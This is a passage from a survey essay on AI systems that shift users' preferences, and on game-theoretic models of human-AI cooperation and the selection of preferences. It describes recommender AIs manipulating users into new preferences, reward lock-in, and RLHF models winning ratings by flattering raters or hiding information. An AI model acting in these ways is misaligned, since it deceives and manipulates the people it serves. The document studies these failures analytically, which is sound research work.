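Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come close to this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

Bob is better off with 800 than with 100 only if his satisfaction adds up across days and natural Bob and influenced Bob use the same units. If becoming a conspiracy theorist just makes Bob rate everything more vehemently, the AI is treating a change in how he talks as a gain in his welfare. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, raises a related doubt about economic measures of welfare, because what people choose is weaker evidence of what is good for them when the system that satisfies their wants also helped create those wants.

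The initial reward objective avoids this by evaluating every day with the reward function Bob has on the first day. If he starts in his natural state, the AI leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learns his reward function, the AI shows him the content every day. If he somehow returned to his natural state, the AI would make him a conspiracy theorist again, against his wishes at that point. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining on new feedback may not undo it, because Bob will keep asking to stay in the influenced state as long as he is kept there.

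Optimizing for a person's initial reward can also push them away from the preferences it is meant to serve. In an example the paper adapts from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He won't pursue this on his own, but an AI could motivate him to. An AI that serves his initial ambition gets him writing and keeps him writing, even though he hates being a poet once he becomes one and scores each step of that life at −10.

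The AI gains nothing from the change in Derek's preferences, which is a side effect of making him a poet. Carroll and colleagues still count it as influence because they compare what happens with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if, under every policy that is optimal for it, the probability distribution over how the person's reward function develops differs from the distribution under inaction. Some earlier definitions covered only cases in which the AI gains by controlling the person's preferences. The broader definition requires a clear notion of inaction, which is unclear for a news feed because it has to show its readers something.

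### How far ahead the AI plans

Shortening an AI's planning horizon prevents some influence. For example, an AI that plans only two days ahead doesn't try to influence Bob. An AI that never plans beyond five steps can't learn a manipulation that takes ten, and influence often lowers reward at first, a loss that only later rewards can make up for.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for people who have two possible reward functions and can't change back once the AI has switched them. Suppose the average reward per step after the switch can be higher than the best average without it. Real-time reward then creates an influence incentive if the horizon is long enough, because a longer horizon spreads any reward lost in making the switch over more steps.

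But a short horizon makes other kinds of influence worse. Clickbait earns a recommender more reward now but disillusions users, which lowers its reward later. A system that plans only one step ahead serves clickbait whenever a trusting user is likely to click, while one that plans further ahead can take the later loss into account. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

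In some cases, an AI benefits from influencing a person only if it plans a moderate number of steps ahead. In one of the paper's constructed cases, the AI earns a reward of 1 per step by leaving the person alone. If it influences her, it loses 10 on each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, with the reward falling by 1 each step. An AI that plans up to 5 steps ahead leaves her alone, one that plans 6 to 15 steps ahead influences her, and one that plans 16 or more leaves her alone again. A developer who shortened the planning horizon from 20 steps to 10 as a precaution would therefore cause the AI to influence her.

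### Eight ways to choose whose evaluation counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table shows which self's evaluation each objective uses and what an AI maximising it would do with Bob and Derek.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real-time reward** | The person as he is at each step | Influences him | Leaves him alone |
| **Final reward** | The person as he is at the end | Influences him | Makes him a poet, then stops at the last step |
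| **Initial reward** | The person as he was at the start | Keeps him as he started | Makes him a poet |
| **Natural-shifts reward** | The person as he would have been at each step without the AI | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| **Constrained real-time reward** | The person as he is at each step, but the AI may not change how his reward function evolves | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
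| **Myopic reward** | The person as he is now, for one step only | Keeps him as he is | Makes him a poet |
| **Privileged reward** | One version of the person, picked by the designer | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| **ParetoUD** | Every version of the person | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Final reward is attractive because people often judge more wisely in hindsight. It also gives the AI the most freedom to manipulate, since the judgments of earlier selves don't count. Even with a horizon of one day, showing Bob the content earns a reward of 100 from the Bob it creates, compared with 10 for doing nothing. With Derek, the AI stops encouraging him at the last step so that he longs to be a poet again when he looks back. Ordinary RLHF is similar because raters judge an answer after reading it, so a model can get higher ratings by flattering them, sounding authoritative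 or hiding information.

Natural-shifts reward is meant to avoid lock-in by letting preferences develop as they would have without the AI. But Derek would have gone on wanting to be a poet, so the AI makes him one. This objective also doesn't reward the AI for helping someone develop better preferences than they would have reached unaided. Constrained real-time reward rules out all influence, which defeats much of the purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot. Myopic reward does not solve the clickbait problem and makes the AI less capable. It can also be hard to tell whether a trained system is myopic.

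Privileged reward works well if the designer picks the right self. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" is a proposal of this kind, in which the AI serves what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. The designer still has to work out what they would want. Derek's case also shows that serving a single reward function, however well chosen, can turn the person against it.

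Philosophers face the same difficulty in choices that involve no AI. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul discusses decisions, such as whether to have a child, that may change what a person cares about in ways she can't imagine beforehand. Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes that a person use a weighted combination of the values of her past, present and future selves. For Bob, the result of a weighted average depends on the weights. With equal weights the AI influences him every day, and it leaves him alone only if natural Bob gets about 65% of the weight or more.

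Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, avoids choosing among a person's possible selves. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires the AI's policy to score at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. The AI then picks a Pareto efficient policy from those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy is better under one reward function and at least as good under all the others. Natural Bob objects to any conspiracy content, so only inaction passes. The same will happen in many settings, making the AI useless.

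ParetoUD can also be too permissive, because it compares total scores. Suppose the AI can offer Bob a service worth an extra 120 a day to him in either state, with or without conspiracy content. If it provides both the service and the content every day, natural Bob scores each day at 20, which is better than the 10 he gives to inaction, and influenced Bob scores it at 220, so the policy passes. It is also Pareto efficient, since any other policy would be worse for influenced Bob. ParetoUD therefore allows the AI to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist as long as it is useful enough in other ways. It only protects him from being worse off than with no AI at all, which is weak protection when people find a product hard to do without.

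Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their examples are toy problems that prove such failures are possible but don't show how often they happen. The researchers are not fatalistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, usually in ways the friends find acceptable, without a theory of which wishes to serve.

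### Putting preferences into the state

An engineer might object that none of this needs a new kind of model, because the AI can treat the person's preferences as part of the state. The state becomes the pair (s, θ), a single reward function takes that pair as input, and the DR-MDP becomes an ordinary MDP with a well-defined best policy.

This is mathematically correct. Carroll and colleagues prove that for any utility function U over histories, there is an MDP with the same optimal policies. In their construction, the state records the history so far, and the reward is zero until the last step, when it equals U.

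But someone has to choose U before the construction can begin. An engineer who puts θ into the state must still decide what number to assign to a day on which natural Bob becomes influenced Bob. Using the score given by the Bob who starts the day produces real-time reward, with the consequences described above, while using another Bob's score produces one of the other objectives. Solving the MDP gives the best policy for whichever number the engineer chooses.

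The structure of the problem also can't determine the right choice. The paper's example is Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can either nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. A nudge would give her energy, and she would then rate a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Bob's case has the same numbers, yet many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. A rule based only on the numbers must treat the two cases alike.

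The designer could add labels to the model that distinguish exercise from conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues accept that this works in simple cases. But a social media feed may influence people's hobbies, travel plans and politics at once, and the designer would need to judge every such influence in advance.

### Limits on how preferences change

Kanwal and Tran propose limiting how preferences change instead of trying to prevent all influence. They criticise ParetoUD because it would probably recommend inaction in most real settings. Their framework, Constructive Alignment, separates variables that a DR-MDP may combine. Its state includes the world x, the person's preferences θ and her beliefs b about the world. The AI's action a and the interaction structure m both affect this state, where m covers how the system presents options and asks for input. If a company starts requiring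 three taps to refuse a suggestion, it has changed m, even if its AI makes the same suggestions as before.

The AI maximises an estimate of the person's well-being over the whole interaction, subject to five constraints. It must limit conflict among the layers of her preferences, which run from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values. At the end, she should not reject too much of what has happened. The AI must keep her preferences within a certain distance of where they would have been under some baseline policy. It must not, on average, make the beliefs behind her preferences less accurate. And the less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open. Kanwal and Tran give formulas for all of these constraints except the last.

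Bob shows which constraints do the work. A convinced conspiracy theorist will endorse his own conversion, so asking him at the end has the same weakness as final reward. The constraint on beliefs does protect him if the theories are false. But it applies only to factual errors, so it wouldn't stop an AI that gradually changed his political values without telling him anything untrue. That leaves the limit on influence, which uses this distance:

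Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

Here π is the AI's policy, π₀ is the baseline, E is an average over all possible outcomes, and d is some measure of distance. Δ(t) must stay below a maximum δ at every step, and its sum over all steps must stay within a budget B.

Because this formula uses averages, it can miss large changes in individual users. Let θ be 0 for natural Bob and 1 for influenced Bob, and let δ be 0.2. An AI that converts every user has a distance of 1 and fails. An AI that completely converts one user in five, chosen at random, has a distance of 0.2 and passes if the total budget is large enough. An AI that pushed half its users to one political extreme and half to the other could have a distance of zero. A limit on each user's change would rule out the last two AIs. Kanwal and Tran also intend δ to limit the speed of change, but the formula limits the distance from the baseline,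 regardless of how slowly the change happened.

Even a better formula would leave the hardest choices open. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right baseline for an educational AI might be a human tutor, since comparing it with no teaching would count learning as interference. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention guards against manipulation but is a poor standard for someone whose existing path involves addiction or violence. The constraints can also be incompatible. If a person's values and habits already conflict badly, leaving her alone may break the limit on conflict, while helping her change may break the limit on influence. The framework doesn't specify the distance measure, the baseline or the size of any limit. Kanwal and Tran present it as a way to make these choices explicit, and they don't claim that their five constraints are the only reasonable ones.

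### A person who sees the influence coming

A DR-MDP has one optimiser, the AI. It represents Bob only as a set of scores and a rule for how he changes, so he can't take precautions or exaggerate. If he could, the model would become a game in which his choices and the AI's together determine what he wants next.

Suppose natural Bob decides whether to install the AI for ten days. Its ordinary services give him 10 a day if it shows him no conspiracy content, and if he doesn't install it, both get 0. Once installed, an AI that maximises real-time reward will influence him, because that earns it 800 instead of 100. Natural Bob scores ten days of conspiracy content at −1,000, so if he foresees this he won't install it, and both get 0. Each would have got 100 if he had installed it and it hadn't influenced him. A promise not to influence him wouldn't help, because the AI would do better by breaking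 it once installed.

Bob would install the AI if he could first block conspiracy content in a way that his later self couldn't undo. Alice's request to her assistant is an attempt to bind her later self in the same way. However, this kind of restriction risks lock-in. If Alice's doctor later finds that her diagnosis was wrong, the assistant will keep refusing her food that she now has good reason to want.

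Bob might also misreport his preferences. Carroll and colleagues consider this in response to the objection that natural Bob would have scored becoming a conspiracy theorist low enough to prevent it if it were really so bad. Over ten days, he could do so by scoring the first exposure at −900. Influencing him would then earn the AI a total of 0, less than the 100 it gets by leaving him alone. But influenced Bob could respond by raising his own scores from 100 to 120, which would bring the total to 180. Natural Bob would then lower his score further, and so on without end, so the two have no equilibrium.

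Limiting the scale changes the result, so the rules for reporting preferences can matter as much as the preferences. If every score must lie between −100 and 100, natural Bob can give 100 to each day the AI leaves him alone. The AI then earns the highest possible total by leaving him alone, and influenced Bob can't offer it a higher one. However, the AI can no longer learn from Bob's scores which of its services he values.

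### Learning preferences that drift

In the models so far, the designer knows every reward function the person might have and how each action would change it. A real assistant has to infer both from what people say and do.

Cai and colleagues describe a general model for this, taken from ProgressGym, a 2024 project by Qiu and colleagues. ProgressGym treats alignment as a matter of moral progress and studies how historical data on moral views can guide future decisions. In the model, people's values are a latent state, so the AI can't observe them directly. The values change over time according to some rule, the AI receives observations that depend on them, and a utility function scores the whole history.

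A small example shows the effect of treating preferences as a latent state that can change. Each week, an assistant suggests a healthy meal to a user. A user who wants to eat healthily accepts 90% of the time, and one who doesn't accepts 30% of the time. The assistant initially considers both equally likely, then sees ten acceptances in a row. If it assumes that preferences never change, it becomes 99.998% sure that the user wants to eat healthily, and it takes six refusals in a row before it thinks the opposite is more likely. If it assumes a 5% chance each week that the preference has switched, it never becomes more than about 97% sure, and two refusals bring it down to 20%. An assistant that allows for change is therefore much less likely to dismiss a real change of mind as a mistake, the error that may lead an AI in the off-switch game to ignore the switch. But it will also overreact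 more often when the user refuses a meal for no particular reason.

Developers who train language models on comparisons can allow for drift by giving old comparisons less weight. In a time-weighted Bradley-Terry model, they choose the scores r that maximise

Σᵢ γ^(age of comparison i) · log P_r(the winner of comparison i beats the loser)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a developer collects ten comparisons a month for a year. People prefer long answers 90% of the time for nine months, then 20% of the time for the last three. With equal weights, the model estimates that they prefer long answers 72.5% of the time, which was never true in any month. If each month counts half as much as the month after it, the estimate is 29%. The developer pays for this in precision, since the 120 comparisons now carry about as much information as 30 would with equal weights. Non-stationary preference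 optimisation applies the same idea when training a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

Giving recent feedback more weight also favours people's current preferences over their earlier ones. That makes sense if people changed their minds for their own reasons. But if last year's model changed their minds, the developer will train this year's model to satisfy preferences that last year's model produced.

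Another approach is to judge satisfaction over a whole history. Cai and colleagues credit Klassen and colleagues (2024) with a framework of this kind, in which whether an action is good can depend on everything that came before. Suppose an assistant orders dinner for three flatmates, two of whom prefer pizza and one curry. A nightly majority vote would give them pizza every night. If the assistant must instead satisfy everyone at least one night in three, pizza is acceptable tonight but not after two pizza nights in a row. A designer could treat Alice's earlier and later selves like the flatmates and require the assistant to give each of them something. The designer would still have to decide how much each self is owed, and whether a self that the assistant created is owed anything.

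Learning under drift was still an open problem when Cai and colleagues surveyed it in 2026. Much of the work they describe concerns a different kind of drift, in which continued training gradually overwrites a model's good behaviour. The remedies include keeping each update small and retraining on synthetic examples of earlier material. These could hinder a developer who wants the model to follow people's changing preferences, because preserving old behaviour can also preserve outdated preferences. Most existing methods try to retain everything. Cai and colleagues suggest protecting only the knowledge that matters most for safety, which would require someone to decide which values to protect.

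### One change in behaviour, three explanations

Even a perfect record of what people choose may not reveal why their choices changed. Suppose Alice's assistant regularly asks her to choose between a salad and a burger. Her choices follow a Bradley-Terry model in which the log-odds of choosing the salad are

w × h − 1

where w is how much she cares about health, h is how much healthier she believes the salad to be, and 1 is how much better the burger tastes to her. In January, w is 2 and h is 1, so she chooses the salad 73% of the time. By June she chooses it only 38% of the time, which means that w × h has fallen from 2 to 0.5.

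Alice may care less about her health than she did, so that w has fallen to 0.5. Or she may care just as much but have learned from her doctor that an occasional burger will do her little harm, so that h has fallen to 0.25. Or the assistant, having learned that relaxed users give higher ratings, may have told her falsely that diet hardly matters, which would also lower h to 0.25. All three produce the same choices, because the choices depend only on the product of w and h, so more comparisons between salads and burgers won't show which one happened.

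If the doctor reassured Alice, the assistant can order the burger. If the assistant misled her, it should correct what it told her before ordering anything. If she simply cares less about health than she did, the assistant still faces the original question of whether to follow her earlier or current preferences.

Other evidence can narrow this down. Her choices among other foods would help if she had changed her mind only about burgers, but not if she had come to think that diet in general matters little. The developer could ask her what she believes, or give her accurate information and see whether she goes back to salads. Kanwal and Tran report that in their earlier research, correcting students' mistaken theories about learning changed their educational preferences. But Carroll and colleagues cite results showing that no method can, in general, separate people's biases from their preferences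 using behaviour alone, so any such inference also depends on assumptions about how people reason.

The developer could test whether the assistant caused the change by withholding its reassuring messages from a random half of users and comparing the two groups. If only the users who received the messages gave up salads, the messages were the cause. That wouldn't show whether the messages were manipulative, because honest advice from a doctor could produce the same difference. The developer would also have to read what the assistant said, check whether it was true, and judge whether it was a fair way to change someone's mind.

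## Preferences about other players, and how selection changes them

An AI that influences Bob changes what he wants for himself, but people also have relational preferences, which concern others. For example, a friend may refuse to pay for a man who always forgets his wallet. A modeller can represent some of these preferences by changing the game's payoffs, while others require a new definition of equilibrium. Preferences that make people earn less than their neighbors may die out, and AI agents can affect who earns less.

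### Changing the numbers in the table

In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a modeller can make Row altruistic by adding α times Column's payoff to hers. If Column cooperates, cooperating lowers Row's own payoff by 2 and raises his by 3, so she cooperates if α is at least 2/3. If Column defects, cooperating lowers her own payoff by only 1 and raises his by 4, so she cooperates if α is at least 1/4. Anyone altruistic enough to cooperate with a cooperator would therefore also cooperate with a defector. Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, used this argument against constant altruism, because people tend to cooperate when they expect cooperation and defect when they expect defection.

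A bonus for mutual cooperation fits that pattern better. If Row gets an extra 3 whenever both players cooperate, mutual cooperation is worth 6 to her. She now prefers to cooperate with a cooperator (6 against 5) and to defect against a defector (1 against 0). This makes her a conditional cooperator, someone who prefers to cooperate if the other side is likely enough to cooperate too. Here, that probability must be at least one half.

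Row may also care what kind of person Column is. In Levine (1998), *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, each player's payoff is her own income plus a weight times her opponent's income. The weight is private, varies from person to person, and depends on how altruistic she believes her opponent is. For example, suppose Row's weight is the average of her own altruism, 0.8, and Column's. If his is also 0.8, her weight is 0.8 and she will cooperate if he does. If he is spiteful, with an altruism of −0.4, her weight drops to 0.2 and she defects.

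Row can't see whether Column is kind or spiteful, so Harsanyi's method gives her probabilities over the two types. If kind players cooperate and spiteful ones defect, she does best to cooperate when at least a third of players are kind. Levine used results from bargaining experiments to estimate how altruism and spite vary in the population, and researchers have since estimated the social preferences of language models. In all these cases, the modeller can still use an ordinary equilibrium.

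### Payoffs that depend on beliefs

Ordinary equilibrium analysis fails when a payoff depends on what someone expects. Suppose a restaurant guest tips only to avoid disappointing the waiter. He loses 1 for every unit he tips, and 2 for every unit by which the tip falls short of what he thinks the waiter expects. His best tip is therefore the amount he thinks the waiter expects. If he is right about what the waiter expects, he leaves 5 when the waiter expects 5 and nothing when the waiter expects nothing, so the waiter's expectation turns out to be correct in both cases. A payoff table with one number for each tip can't represent this, because a tip of 5 is the guest's best choice in the first case and worse than leaving nothing in the second.

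In 1989, John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced psychological games, in which payoffs depend on beliefs as well as actions, to deal with such cases. In equilibrium, each player does the best she can given her beliefs, and those beliefs are correct, including her beliefs about what the others believe. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2009), in *Dynamic psychological games*, developed the theory for games that unfold over several moves. They argue that emotions, reciprocity based on intentions, and concern for other people's opinions can all make payoffs depend on beliefs.

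Rabin used this framework to model reciprocity. His players judge kindness by comparing what someone did with what he could have done. Column's kindness to Row is

(what he gives her − her equitable payoff) / (the most he could give her − the least he could give her)

Her equitable payoff is halfway between the highest and lowest payoffs he could give her without waste, meaning without choosing an outcome that another option would improve for one of them at no cost to the other. Row then maximizes

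her material payoff + (his kindness to her) × (1 + her kindness to him)

If he is kind, she gains by being kind in return. If he is unkind, the product rewards her for hurting him.

Suppose the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma are 5X, 3X, X and 0, where X is the size of the stakes. If Row cooperates, Column can give her 3X by cooperating or 0 by defecting, so her equitable payoff is 1.5X and the kindness of cooperating is 1/2. When both players expect cooperation, Row gets 3X + 0.75 by cooperating and 5X + 0.25 by defecting. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if X is at most 1/4. Mutual defection is an equilibrium at any stakes, because each player regards the other as unkind, and defecting both raises a player's own payoff and hurts the other player. Rabin didn't specify what one unit of X is worth in money, so the model predicts that goodwill matters less as the stakes rise,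 but not the dollar amount at which mutual cooperation stops being an equilibrium.

Rabin used a game in which two people choose between the opera and a boxing match to show that no ordinary payoff table can represent these preferences. She prefers the opera and he prefers boxing, but both would rather go together than alone. If both expect to meet at the boxing match, she is content to go there. Now suppose both expect her to go to the opera and him to go to the boxing match. She concludes that he is giving up her company to spite her, and if the stakes are low enough, she goes to the opera alone. Her best reply changes even though he goes to the boxing match in both cases, and a table that depends only on actions can't represent that change. Rabin mentions a counterargument by Van Kolpin that conventional game theory can handle these games if the modeller treats the choice of beliefs as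 part of each player's strategy. This keeps the old definition of equilibrium but makes the game much larger.

| What Row cares about | What the modeller changes | Kind of equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Column's income | The numbers in the table | Ordinary |
| Whether both cooperate | The numbers in the table | Ordinary |
| What kind of person Column is | Adds types and probabilities over them | Ordinary, with hidden types |
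| What Column intends or expects | Makes payoffs depend on beliefs | Psychological |

The distinction matters when one player has no choice but to cooperate. A conditional cooperator with a bonus of 3 still cooperates with him, because she gets the bonus whatever his reasons. Rabin's players defect, because they feel no gratitude to someone who has no choice. Rewards and penalties can weaken goodwill in a similar way. The same issue arises with an AI that is unable to defect.

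Reciprocity doesn't guarantee friendly relations either. Rabin proved that every game has at least one equilibrium in which the players don't feel positively about each other. He also proved that no equilibrium has one player being kind while the other is unkind.

### Berge equilibrium

*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* proposes to model cooperation between humans and advanced AI as a Berge equilibrium. In a two-player Berge equilibrium, neither player can raise the other's payoff by changing her own strategy, whereas in a Nash equilibrium neither can raise her own payoff. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is a Berge equilibrium, since a player who switched to defection would cut the other's payoff from 3 to 0. Mutual defection is not, since switching to cooperation would raise the other's payoff from 1 to 5.

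With two players, this needs no new mathematics, because the Berge equilibria of a game are the Nash equilibria of the same game with the players' payoffs swapped. The proposal therefore rests on the assumption that each side already seeks the other's good. An AI that always does what is best for a person is already aligned with her, once it knows what that is. A Berge equilibrium describes such an AI but doesn't explain how to get one. The main thing it adds to an assistance game is that people would have to serve the AI's interests too.

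The proposal has three requirements. Each side must know the other's utility function well enough to maximize it, and must believe that the other is trying to do the same. Each must also be able to detect defection, which must damage the defector's reputation. By the paper's own account, current AI development meets none of these requirements. Even developers can't read an AI's utility function, and AI systems have no reason to believe that people are maximizing their welfare and no means of dealing with people who defect. The proposed remedy is "autonomy-supporting parenting", in which people give an AI strong guidance at first and gradually hand over decisions as it proves cooperative.

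The requirement about reputation doesn't fit the rest of the proposal. Players who want only each other's good have no reason to defect, so they don't need to fear for their reputations. If they do need that fear to cooperate, they also care about themselves, and the ordinary theory of repeated games can explain their cooperation.

Rabin's results give another reason for doubt. His "mutual-max" outcomes, in which each player maximizes the other's material payoff, are two-player Berge equilibria. He proved that such an outcome is stable among reciprocating players if both are being kind and the stakes are small enough. At large stakes, outcomes that aren't Nash equilibria stop being stable. Reciprocity of Rabin's kind would therefore be least reliable in conflicts between humanity and a very capable AI over resources or control, where the stakes would be enormous and the proposal depends on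 reciprocity most.

Besides Berge equilibrium, the proposal draws on the hypothesis that people prefer to follow their own moral norms whatever the financial consequences, and on Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared signal recommends an action to each player, and nobody gains by ignoring the recommendation if the others follow theirs. Traffic lights work this way, and the paper suggests that a publicly negotiated constitution could do the same for people and AI. Whether these three ideas together would produce a stable equilibrium is an open question.

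### Why it matters who can see a preference

Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced the indirect evolutionary approach in 1992 to study which preferences last. In this approach, people act on their preferences, and the material payoffs from their actions determine which preferences spread. For example, a conditional cooperator acts as if mutual cooperation were worth 6 to her, but how well her preferences spread depends on the material payoff of 3 that she gets from it.

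The simplest rule for how they spread is the replicator equation. If x is the share of conditional cooperators in the population, and F_c and F_s are the average material payoffs of conditional cooperators and selfish people, then

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(F_c − F_s)

The share rises when conditional cooperators earn more than selfish people and falls when they earn less.

Suppose people meet at random and can see each other's preferences, and a share x of them are conditional cooperators. Conditional cooperators cooperate with each other, earning 3, and defect against selfish people, earning 1, so they earn 3x + (1 − x) = 1 + 2x on average. Selfish people always meet defection and earn 1. Conditional cooperators earn more for any x above 0, so they take over.

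Now suppose nobody can see anyone else's preferences. If fewer than half the people are conditional cooperators, they expect defection too often to risk cooperating. Everyone defects and earns 1, so the shares don't change. If more than half are conditional cooperators, they can cooperate with everyone. They then earn 3x, while selfish people earn 5x + (1 − x) = 1 + 4x, which is always more. So as long as the conditional cooperators cooperate, their share falls until it reaches one half.

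Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya generalized this contrast in 2007. If players can observe each other's preferences, only efficient outcomes can be stable. If they can't, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with material payoffs, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection.

Ao and Wu (2026) review several of the intermediate cases in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*. Robert Frank argued in 1987 that a conscience can leave its owner better off if it gives off signals that others can partly read. But selfish people may learn to imitate the signals, which then become less informative. Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson suggested that this could lead to an endless cycle of new signals and new imitators.

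Unselfish preferences can also survive if people tend to meet others of their own type. Suppose half of all meetings are between people of the same type and the rest are random. With the payoffs above, conditional cooperators who cooperate with everyone earn more than selfish people at any share of the population below 100%, even though nobody can see anyone's preferences.

### An AI that cannot defect

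Ao and Wu study what happens when people can show that they will cooperate by choosing an AI agent that rules out defection. They call this a moral AI, but the term refers only to the constraint, not to any preferences of the AI's own. The alternative is an unconstrained AI that can cooperate or defect. Two people meet at random and each chooses an AI. They see each other's choice of AI, but not each other's preferences, and then play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

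With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a bonus of 3 for mutual cooperation, people cooperate without AI only if at least half of them are conditional cooperators. If only a third are, then without AI everyone defects and earns 1.

Selfish people never choose the constrained AI, because it would stop them from defecting. A conditional cooperator has more to gain from it. If she meets another conditional cooperator who has the unconstrained AI, he knows from her constraint that she will cooperate, so he cooperates too. She gains 6 − 1 = 5 because they both cooperate instead of both defecting. If she meets a selfish person, he exploits her and she loses 1. If she meets someone with the constrained AI, her choice of AI makes no difference because she would cooperate either way.

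When nobody has adopted the constrained AI, adopting it is worth 5x − (1 − x), which is positive if x is above one sixth. The benefit shrinks as more people adopt, since fewer conditional cooperators still need reassurance. If x is one third, adoption settles at 60% of conditional cooperators, where the expected gain and loss are equal. The table shows each group's material payoff at that point.

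| Group | Share of population | Average material payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Conditional cooperators with the constrained AI** | 20% | 1.0 |
| **Conditional cooperators with the unconstrained AI** | 13% | 1.4 |
| **Selfish people** | 67% | 1.8 |

Nobody earns less than they did without AI, and average income rises from 1 to about 1.59. Conditional cooperators are also better off by their own standards, because their average payoff with the bonus included is 2. But selfish people gain the most money, since they can defect against the 20% who are bound to cooperate.

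If preferences spread when they earn more, the share of conditional cooperators now falls. When it reaches a quarter, 40% of them use the constrained AI. When it reaches a fifth, 20% do. As the share approaches one sixth, adoption approaches zero and cooperation disappears. Everyone then earns 1 again, as they would have without AI, but the population has half as many conditional cooperators as before. If a later invention helped conditional cooperators recognize each other, there would be fewer of them to benefit.

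Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that constrained AIs may be outcompeted because an unconstrained AI can behave well when that is advantageous and still have other options. Ao and Wu reach a similar conclusion for nearly the opposite reason. In their model, the constraint is valuable, and people stop using it only because its success shrinks the group that wants it.

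The result depends on treating conditional cooperation as a bonus for an outcome. If people reciprocated as in Rabin's model and thought of the constrained AI as having no choice, they would defect against it, so the constraint would bring no benefit and nobody would adopt it. People might instead give the user credit for choosing the constraint, which would restore the benefit. Ao and Wu cite experimental evidence that conditional cooperators exist, but note that it doesn't establish that their preferences take the form of a bonus for an outcome.

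### Selection and changes of mind

In Ao and Wu's model, each person's preferences stay the same within an interaction. The population becomes more selfish because selfish people do better, which doesn't require anyone to change their mind. Ao and Wu distinguish this from a change within a person, such as Bob's.

The distinction is less clear when we consider how preferences spread. If selfish people have more children who take after them, or if businesses run by cooperative people close down, the mix of preferences in the population changes but no individual's preferences do. If people copy the attitudes of richer neighbors, individuals' preferences change, and the replicator equation can describe that process equally well. Researchers who found fewer conditional cooperators in a survey than ten years earlier couldn't tell which had happened unless they had surveyed the same people both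 times.

A rule against manipulative AI might have protected Bob, but it wouldn't stop this decline, because the constrained AI deceives nobody and doesn't try to influence anyone's values. Stopping the decline would require changing what selfish people can gain from those who cooperate.

The model also gives no timescale for the decline. Ao and Wu assume that preferences change more slowly than behavior, but the decline could take years or generations, and other influences on people's values might outweigh it in the meantime.

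### Hidden labels, leaky constraints and the right to refuse

Ao and Wu examine three changes to their model. The first makes the choice of AI harder to observe. The Agent2Agent Protocol, an existing standard for communication between AI agents, requires each agent to publish a card with information such as its provider, version and capabilities, but the card doesn't certify what the agent is unable to do. If each person sees the other's AI only with probability ρ, people start adopting the constrained AI when the share of conditional cooperators is above 1/(6ρ) instead of 1/6. (The formula holds here for ρ above one third.) If people see the other's AI half the time, a population with one third conditional cooperators never adopts the constrained AI, so it gets no cooperation but doesn't lose any conditional cooperators.

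Unreliable constraints have the opposite effect. Suppose the constraint fails 20% of the time and leaves the user free to choose. Other conditional cooperators still trust it enough to cooperate, and the user can sometimes protect herself against a selfish opponent or take advantage of someone. This makes the constrained AI more attractive, so people keep using it until the share of conditional cooperators falls to one seventh. A slightly less reliable constraint would last longer in the market and do more damage to the preferences that support it. Ao and Wu's proof covers only fairly small failure rates, below one third with these payoffs.

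The right to refuse a match can change the outcome. Suppose each person can walk away after seeing the other's AI, and if either does, both get less than the 3 they would earn from mutual cooperation. In one equilibrium, everyone chooses the constrained AI and refuses to deal with anyone who hasn't. Even selfish people choose it, because otherwise no one would deal with them. The AI makes them cooperate without changing their preferences, and since everyone earns 3, selection no longer favors selfishness.

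However, this is only one of several equilibria. Suppose walking away is worth 0.5 and one person in eight is a conditional cooperator, which is too few for anyone to adopt the constrained AI in the original model. In another equilibrium, all the conditional cooperators adopt it and refuse to play with everyone else, while selfish people use unconstrained AIs and defect against each other. Conditional cooperators earn about 0.81 and selfish people about 0.94, because most of the conditional cooperators' meetings end in refusal. In this equilibrium, the right to refuse makes cooperative preferences decline even further than they did in the original model.

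Ao and Wu prove that selfish people earn at least as much as conditional cooperators in every equilibrium of the game with refusal, because a selfish person can always choose the same AI and accept the same partners as a conditional cooperator, then defect whenever the AI allows it. The right to refuse can therefore stop the decline of cooperative preferences but can't reverse it. The model doesn't determine which equilibrium people will reach.

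### Selection among AIs

In Ao and Wu's model, AIs spread only when people choose them. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) explains how self-copying machines could instead crowd out all production for people.

Each firm in their economy owns one machine and decides how much electricity to give it. The machine's software then divides the output between copies of the machine and consumer goods. An efficient machine makes exactly one copy, which replaces it, and uses the rest of its output for consumer goods. A small error in the software might cause a machine to make 1.01 copies.

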